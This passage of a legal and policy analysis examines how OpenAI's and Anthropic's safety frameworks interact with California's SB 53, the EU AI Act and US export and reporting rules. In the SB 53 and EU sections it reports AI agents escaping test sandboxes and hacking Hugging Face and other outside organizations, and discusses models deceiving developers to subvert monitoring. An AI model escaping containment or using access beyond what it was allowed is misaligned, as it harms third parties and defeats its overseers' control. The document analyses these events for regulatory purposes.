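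The new framework takes its scope from the California and EU definitions, so whether it covers a model also depends on the computing power used to train it. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't rely on legal compute thresholds. If a more efficient method let OpenAI train a dangerous model with less computing power than either law specifies, only the voluntary Preparedness Framework would apply to it.

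### How the Preparedness Framework might still matter in law

The attorney general would have at least three ways to bring the Preparedness Framework into a case under SB 53, though none is certain to work.

The first relies on the act's definition. The Preparedness Framework is a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so it could qualify as a frontier AI framework whatever OpenAI calls it. But the act requires "a" framework and penalizes a developer that fails to comply with "its own" framework, which suggests one document per company, and OpenAI has stated which document that is.

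The attorney general could also use OpenAI's cross-references. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that this document and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. A court might treat that appendix as part of the binding document, but treating the whole Preparedness Framework as binding because of one reference to an appendix would be a much bigger step.

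The ban on misleading statements is probably the most promising route. It covers what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, the statement could violate the act even though breaking the promise did not. A company that broke a promise and said so would face much less legal risk. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would also protect a company in many disputes over ambiguous wording.

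The choice of document also matters for employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who saw OpenAI break only the Preparedness Framework might not be able to claim a violation of the act, and would then have to show reasonable cause to believe that the public faced such a danger.

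SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws in place, so California can enforce those laws too. The attorney general's November suit against OpenAI, over alleged deception about safety, shows that the state is willing to bring wider claims.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic had separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy from the start. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. It sorts capabilities into tiers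 and describes how Anthropic mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

The Responsible Scaling Policy's external review and commitments to delay development therefore probably have no force under SB 53, unless Anthropic has repeated them in the compliance framework. The distinction may not be obvious to the public, since in July 2026 Anthropic listed both documents under a single heading on a page about its voluntary commitments.

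Edits to the voluntary policy can still lead to changes in the binding document. Zhu reproduces the compliance framework's changelog, which lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. On 24 July, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research "to align with" version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had made it harder for a model to count as highly capable. If the compliance framework's new threshold follows the same wording, Anthropic's change to a voluntary document also narrowed a legal duty. Anthropic disclosed the link, but readers can't check exactly what changed because the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework.

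Commitments have also moved in the other direction. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped version 2.2's detailed plans for security audits, which included independent validation of Anthropic's risk assessments and tests by renowned experts. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This statement is much less specific but, unlike those plans, it is in the document that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow.

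### The case for two documents and the case against

With a separate compliance document, employees, regulators and courts know what the law requires of the company. A voluntary policy can then include ambitious goals, early research ideas and categories of risk that no legislature has considered. If every sentence in the policy could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones or replace "will" with "may". In the February 2026 dispute, for example, critics cited an ambiguous row in an OpenAI table as evidence of a legal violation, although OpenAI had written the table in April 2025, before the act existed.

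Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company has made several new voluntary promises since it separated its documents, including regular risk reports. It is hard to know whether it would have made the same promises if SB 53 had applied to them.

The objection is that companies can put their most demanding promises where the state can't easily enforce them and still get public credit for them. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that SB 53 ensures transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". At best, this is true of practices that the act requires or that a company includes in its compliance document. Neither the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February nor OpenAI's halt clause seems to be among them.

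Some critics think the law would be weak even if each company had only one document. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the state's expert report, which warns that "transparency alone is insufficient". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

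The Stanford criticism understates SB 53's duty to comply, which goes further than disclosure. But the criticism becomes more accurate as the binding document becomes vaguer, because a duty to comply with "appropriate" mitigations gives a court little to enforce. The objection to having two documents is therefore strongest when all the concrete promises are in the voluntary one. A company could answer much of that objection by copying a few firm commitments, such as the halt at Critical, into its compliance document and leaving the rest of its policy voluntary.

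### The July incident and the definition of a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a company's framework, but it does depend on a definition. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
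- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior

Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, but the incident reportedly triggered no disclosure rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes this finding to Politico and notes that OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. The finding is unsurprising because the first three categories in the definition require actual harm. Public accounts describe a serious hack, but do not describe deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage.

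The fourth category is harder to judge. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. Whether the incident qualified would depend on how the models got past OpenAI's controls and whether the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

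The committee's analysis lists narrowing the definition of "critical safety incident" among the concessions to opponents, with some categories limited to incidents "that actually result in harm". The act's section on whistleblowers defines the term again, and there unauthorized access to model weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. A theft of weights that caused only financial damage could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower section but not under the other definition.

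OpenAI's binding framework may also have been relevant to the July incident because it states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited connections to the outside. The sentence appears under insider threats in a list of measures for protecting unreleased models. The state could argue that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework if the models had more access than this describes. That argument would be much weaker if the isolation was in place and the models defeated it.

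On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not yet cover a model partway through its first training run. The proposal would address that gap, and under it such conduct could matter before it had injured anyone.

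OpenAI had not supported the bill until after the governor signed it, and the request drew mixed reactions. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought the changes might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could have adopted part of its proposal on its own by amending the Frontier Governance Framework to cover models in training, and SB 53 would then have required it to comply with the amendment. Changing the law would bind its competitors too, which is a fair reason to prefer legislation but also lends some support to the expert's suspicion. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

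### New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its text as nearly identical to SB 53's, including a duty to publish and implement a framework, but with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York's law gives each company another choice of which document to use. OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework for "various frontier AI laws", but the document names only those of California and the EU. If OpenAI also uses it in New York, that state could enforce the document's narrower promises too, and the Preparedness Framework would stay outside both states' laws. A single edit to the shared document would then change OpenAI's obligations in both states. If New York instead required a fuller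 framework, OpenAI might have to write some of its voluntary commitments into a binding document.

Federal law could break the chain at an earlier point by overriding SB 53, which does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". According to the paper on emergency preparedness, preemption would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government's stated goal is a federal framework that can preempt the patchwork of state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology describes two proposals from June 2026: a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and an OpenAI plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the approach of the California, New York and Illinois measures into national law. Congress was still deadlocked in August, when OpenAI's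 chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said he expected a national law in early 2027, after a new Congress had arrived.

The effect of federal preemption would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. Under OpenAI's plan, companies would presumably still have to follow a published framework, but a federal agency might enforce that requirement and might accept a different document. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing the duty to comply, California could no longer use SB 53 to enforce OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks, even if the companies left them unchanged.

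Two other clauses let federal decisions affect SB 53 without preemption. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own incident reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that opts in complies with California's rules by meeting the federal standard, and violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. The state must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, so the drafters planned for the possibility of it weakening.

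The clause on federal contracts has no such protection. If SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. The two parties could therefore set aside part of the state law by contract, and the act doesn't require either of them to tell California.

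## The EU AI Act and its thresholds, standards and dates

SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow the framework it wrote. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets safety duties directly, so a company can't avoid them by naming a different document. But those duties depend on a compute threshold, guidelines, technical standards and start dates, and EU institutions can change each of these without rewording the duties.

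### From training compute to safety duties

The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm at scale across the EU. A developer reaches those rules in four steps:

1. It adds up the computing operations used to train the model. Under the current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a total above 10^25 creates a presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk.
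2. It notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* explains. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.
3. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer owes the duties in Article 55. It must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack.
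4. It shows that it has met these duties by following the Code of Practice, or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be covered by the Act but not by SB 53. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the company's public summary for the EU.

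Several decisions could change the outcome for a model without any edit to Article 55:

| Element | Who can change it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 10^25 threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | A higher number ends the presumption for models below it |
| The method of counting compute | The Commission, in guidelines | A narrower count moves some models below the threshold |
| One model's classification | The Commission, by designating it or accepting the developer's argument | The duties start or stop for that model |
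| The Code's standing | The Commission, in its assessment of the Code | Signatories may lose a route to showing compliance, but still owe the duties |

A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under a power given by the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states. Either body can block the act within three months, or six if one of them extends the period. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This makes the threshold much harder to change than the definitions in a company's policy, which the company can revise on its own.

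A fixed threshold could also let dangerous models escape the duties as training becomes more efficient, so Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when necessary. The Commission can designate models below the threshold as well. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and the compute used. But while the presumption applies automatically to models above the threshold, the Commission has to notice a model below it and act.

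### Two models near the threshold and a firm that modifies one

Whether a model is covered can depend on how operations are counted. A recital to the act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the count. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 9.5 × 10^24, or 5% below the threshold. The developer then has no Article 55 duties unless the Commission designates the model.

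Suppose the developer also used 1 × 10^24 operations to generate synthetic training data. The total becomes 1.05 × 10^25, which is 5% above the threshold, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it had overlooked the synthetic data, it would have placed the same model below the threshold. Because the developer makes this count first, the Commission would not have received the figure and might have had no reason to question it.

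For a firm that modifies someone else's model, the answer depends on a rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The firm normally becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 1 × 10^25:

- Firm A fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^24 operations. It does not become a provider, even though the model is well above the systemic-risk threshold.
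- Firm B uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It becomes a provider and owes the systemic-risk duties for its version.

Both results depend on another company's figure. If the original developer corrected its figure to 4 × 10^25, the cutoff would rise to about 1.33 × 10^25 and Firm B would no longer count as a provider. If Firm A could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff under the guidelines would instead be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and Firm A would count as a provider because it lacked that information.

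The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from duties they could hardly meet. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take very little compute, so a firm could make a model much more dangerous and stay far below the cutoff. The rule is also only indicative, and the Commission can revise the guidelines that contain it without adopting a delegated act.

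### The Code of Practice and models similar to a safe one

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands the brief duties in Article 55 into detailed commitments on risk assessment, safeguards and reporting.

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Code gives no such presumption, as a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states. This law, which amended the AI Act in July, also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act. The Commission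 now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The same recital appears to cite the wrong article. It says providers can rely on adequate codes under Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but Article 54 is about the representatives that foreign developers appoint in the EU. The rule for systemic-risk models is in Article 55(2). The mistake is probably harmless, because a recital can't override an article and Article 55(2) hasn't changed.

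The Code asks for less when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer does not have to bring in independent external evaluators, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that it may not have to publish summaries either. To use the exemption for a particular risk, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
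- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The exemption is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a slightly smaller version of a model, but it makes the new model's status depend on the assessment of the old one. Suppose a company fully assesses model A, then releases B and C as similarly safe. Six months later, researchers discover that A gives serious help with a biological weapon, which the original tests had missed. This puts the basis for all three models' safety in doubt, although nobody has changed B or C.

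Under the Code, if a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another suitable reference model or to apply the full set of commitments to the models that relied on it. Few of the company policies described earlier cover what happens when the basis for an exemption fails. The weakness of the Code's rule is that it doesn't itself require the company to withdraw B and C during those six months, though the discovery could trigger the company's other commitments to reassess risk.

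If a benchmark missed a dangerous ability in model A, it could easily miss the same ability in model B. The matching scores would look reassuring, and the comparison may not reveal the original mistake. Some reference models may never have had a full assessment under the Code, because a model already on the market when the chapter came out can qualify without one, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

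Under the rule, a newer model can serve as a reference only after it has gone through the full process, so a company apparently can't let small increases in risk accumulate by comparing each new model with the one before it. Anthropic's rule for reporting on internal models, which compares each model with those in earlier reports, lacks this protection.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

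The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas of use, including employment, and a year later to systems in regulated products. Standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards due by then, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance.

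The duties did not legally depend on the standards, so a company could in principle have met the requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy without them. But it would have had to guess what regulators would accept and might have had to redo the work later.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have turned this practical dependency into a legal one. The duties would have started six months (for the listed uses) or twelve months (for regulated products) after the Commission decided that enough standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. If that decision came late or never came, the duties would have started on a set final date.

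The law that took effect on 27 July 2026 sets dates and includes no such decision. It came into force six days before the first group of duties would have started.

| | AI Act as passed in 2024 | November 2025 proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |
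| If standards are late | Duties start without them | Duties wait until the final date | Duties start without them |

The fixed dates in the enacted law are the same as the final dates in the proposal, so duties could have started earlier under the proposal but not later. If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027, the duties for listed uses would have started on 1 September, three months earlier than they now will. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when those duties started, because the final date would have come first.

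The main argument for fixed dates is certainty. Under the proposal, a company might have had only six months' notice of when its duties began. The Commission would also have controlled the trigger, and companies that wanted a delay could have lobbied it to find the available guidance inadequate. Some of those companies help write the standards and might have gained from working slowly. The proposal's final date would have limited how much anyone could gain from delay. Without it, a missing standard could have suspended the duties indefinitely.

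The fixed dates have the same weakness as those in the original act. If standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time. A recital says the Commission should ensure that supporting measures are ready "in due time", but the start dates don't depend on whether it does.

Standards still affect who assesses some products. Some existing product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering the Act's high-risk requirements. If neither exists, it may need an outside body to assess the product, so a lack of standards could lead to a shortage of assessors.

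### Other effects of the new dates and definitions

The postponement also moved the cutoff for exempting existing systems from the duties. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council replaced the original cutoff, 2 August 2026, with whatever start date Article 113 sets.

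Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool in March 2027 and never significantly changes its design. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from the day it went on sale. Under the new dates, it goes on sale before the rules apply, so the company can keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The 16-month delay could therefore exempt that product permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

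The exemption now follows the start dates in Article 113, an arrangement known as a dynamic reference, so any further postponement would automatically exempt more systems. The legislators did not hide this effect, and a recital explains how the exemption works for further copies of the same system, but someone who read only the new start dates would miss it.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk. Components used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Some manufacturers may therefore no longer have high-risk duties, even though the articles that set out those duties have not changed.

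Legislators made such a change more carefully for machinery. They moved the EU's machinery law from one list in an annex to another, which stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying to machinery directly. Because they had traced what relied on the first list, they also told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by delegated act, to apply by 2 August 2028. This will prevent a gap only if the Commission adopts the act on time.

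### The research exemption and the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The general-purpose duties are facing their first test of scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was examining two incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside organizations: the July break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both incidents happened while the developers were testing their models, and the act contains an exemption for testing.

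The act has separate exemptions for scientific and product-oriented research, as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains. The first covers models built solely for scientific research, so it rarely applies to a company that plans to sell its models. The second covers "research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so a developer can cite both the second exemption and the definition to argue that an unreleased model is outside the act.

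Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it doesn't show that the act grants it. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and neither normally happens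 by accident.

The Commission also made a broader argument to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. But the article applies only once someone is the provider of a covered model. On a strict reading, a company could test a highly dangerous model for months and never owe these duties if it decided not to release it.

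Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, which are hard to apply to a model that reaches real systems without anyone selling it.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check whether it meets the act's requirements. An escape from a simulated environment doesn't fit that definition well, even though the agents attacked real organizations.

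The Commission's case against OpenAI may be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model that took part in the break-in. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was its provider and would find it harder to rely on an exemption for testing before release. For the unreleased model, the text seems to support Scannell's position.

The general-purpose duties began to apply in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. If the Commission tried to fine the company for conduct before August, OpenAI could dispute whether the new powers apply retroactively. This problem would not arise for failures that continued after the powers took effect.

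The Commission has so far asked for information but not announced any finding. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Euronews, the Commission's AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were insufficient.

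Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They said that, despite the exemption, the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research and could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

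The Commission could also clarify the exemption through guidance. In its November 2025 proposal, it promised to prioritise guidance on both research exemptions, after companies and researchers asked for help applying them to fields such as medicine. If the guidance treated testing as over once a model escapes, Article 55 would cover more incidents without a change to its text, although the EU's courts could reject that interpretation.

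## US duties tied to an executive order and to export licences

The main federal reporting duty for advanced AI models came from an executive order, so President Trump could end it with one signature, whereas EU legislators took eight months to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Four months later, his administration stopped enforcing an export rule that would have required data centres to meet security standards to receive advanced chips.

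### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The duty to report reached an AI developer in four steps:

1. The Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, supplied the legal authority.
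2. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use that authority within 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.
3. Commerce had to define which models and computing clusters counted. Until it did, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that California later reused in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.
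4. The developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests.

As with SB 53's private reports on internal use, the duty to report test results did not include a duty to test. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, a developer had to report the results of any tests it "has conducted" on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

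The Biden administration announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to compel these reports, but outsiders don't know which developers reported or what they disclosed. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, then tried to put reporting on a regular schedule with a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have notified BIS every quarter of relevant plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but narrowed the definition of a cluster. The order's interim definition covered a cluster with network links of 200 gigabits per second, but the proposed definition started at 300.

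Biden's order also directed Commerce to propose separate regulations that would require US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Biden told Congress in the White House's *House Document 118-75* that the power to do this came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over malicious hacking.

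### What ended with the order and what continued

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, in an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, he argued that existing policies were holding back innovation. He also told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Officials were therefore told to look for actions that relied on Biden's order only after it had been revoked. That December, Trump argued in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI leadership would promote national and economic security.

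| Duty or arrangement | Had it begun by 20 January 2025? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations and on large clusters | Yes, according to the Biden administration | Commerce lost its instruction to require them |
| Quarterly reports under the proposed rule | No | Commerce did not finalise the rule |
| Cloud providers' reports on foreign training runs | No | The instruction ended, but the emergency declaration was separate |
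| Government testing of companies' models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Testing continued |

Revoking the order didn't repeal the Defense Production Act, so the government kept its power under the act. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes the proposed rule as resting mainly on the order and the act together. Commerce could perhaps have finished the rule under the act alone, since it planned to add the rule to its existing regulations for industry surveys. If it had finished the rule before January 2025, revoking the order would not have removed it from those regulations. But the export rule's later history shows that a regulation can remain on the books for a long time without being enforced.

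Testing continued because it relied on the companies' consent. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026.

In June 2026 Trump extended this voluntary approach with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It calls for a framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials could learn more from using a model than from reading a developer's report on it. But developers can decline to take part, and the order says that it doesn't authorise a mandatory regime.

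Several documents still cite Biden's order. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces a note in the US Code that lists it, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) records the proposed rule. The note is harmless because no duty relies on it, but the proposed rule depended on the order for part of its legal and political basis.

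### How an export licence carries a security duty

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The government can attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to guard its building and vet its staff. Suppose a company accepts those conditions to send 5,000 chips to a data centre in country X. If the government later stops requiring licences for country X, the conditions on the first shipment may continue, but the company can send its next 5,000 chips to an unguarded building there. The government has not relaxed the security standard, but the standard applies only to shipments that need a licence.

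A complete ban doesn't create these duties either, because the buyer receives no chips to guard. Licence conditions can protect chips only if the government requires a licence and is willing to grant one.

The Biden administration used such conditions in the AI Diffusion rule, which it issued a week before leaving office. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists the rule's main parts: a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, new controls on the weights of closed models, and revised authorisations for data centres. An authorised operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but it had to meet security requirements.

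The rule took effect immediately, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the changes and 365 days to comply with three paragraphs of the data-centre requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

| Duty | When compliance was due | Position on 13 May 2025 |
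|---|---|---|
| Get a licence to export advanced chips to any country | 15 May 2025 | Not yet begun |
| Get a licence to export closed model weights | 15 May 2025 | Not yet begun |
| Meet baseline security obligations at authorised data centres | 15 January 2026 | Not yet begun |
| Get a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | November 2023 | In operation |

BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries that the rule treated as second-tier. The withdrawal removed protections that were planned but not yet working. This is still a loss for model weights, because none of the later export rules described here replaced the licence.

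The withdrawal was also informal. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. BIS formally rescinded it only in November, so for 18 months anyone who read only the regulations would have found duties that officials had promised not to enforce.

### The older China requirement inside the withdrawn rule

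The last duty in the table predated the Diffusion rule. In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sold to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. This applied even if the buyer was elsewhere, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025 the Diffusion rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the export regulations into the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6.

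Folding the older China requirement into the worldwide one worked as long as the worldwide requirement stood. Once BIS stopped enforcing it, exporters had reason to ask whether the China requirement had gone too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* described the May 2025 instruction as one not to enforce "that rule" and mentioned no exception for the older duties inside it.

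The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said exporters still needed the licence, because BIS had suspended only the new requirements in the Diffusion rule, and the licence requirement predated that rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed.

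BIS is probably right about what officials intended. It would be odd to drop a control on China while relaxing a rule partly because that rule offended friendly countries. But an exporter who followed the text would have found the requirement only in a provision that the Diffusion rule had rewritten. BIS also directed companies to its procedure for disclosing violations, and said the guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. This suggests that BIS thought some shipments might have gone out without licences, though it doesn't prove that any did. One sentence in the May 2025 announcement preserving the 2023 requirement would have removed the ambiguity.

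### A narrower amendment in January 2026

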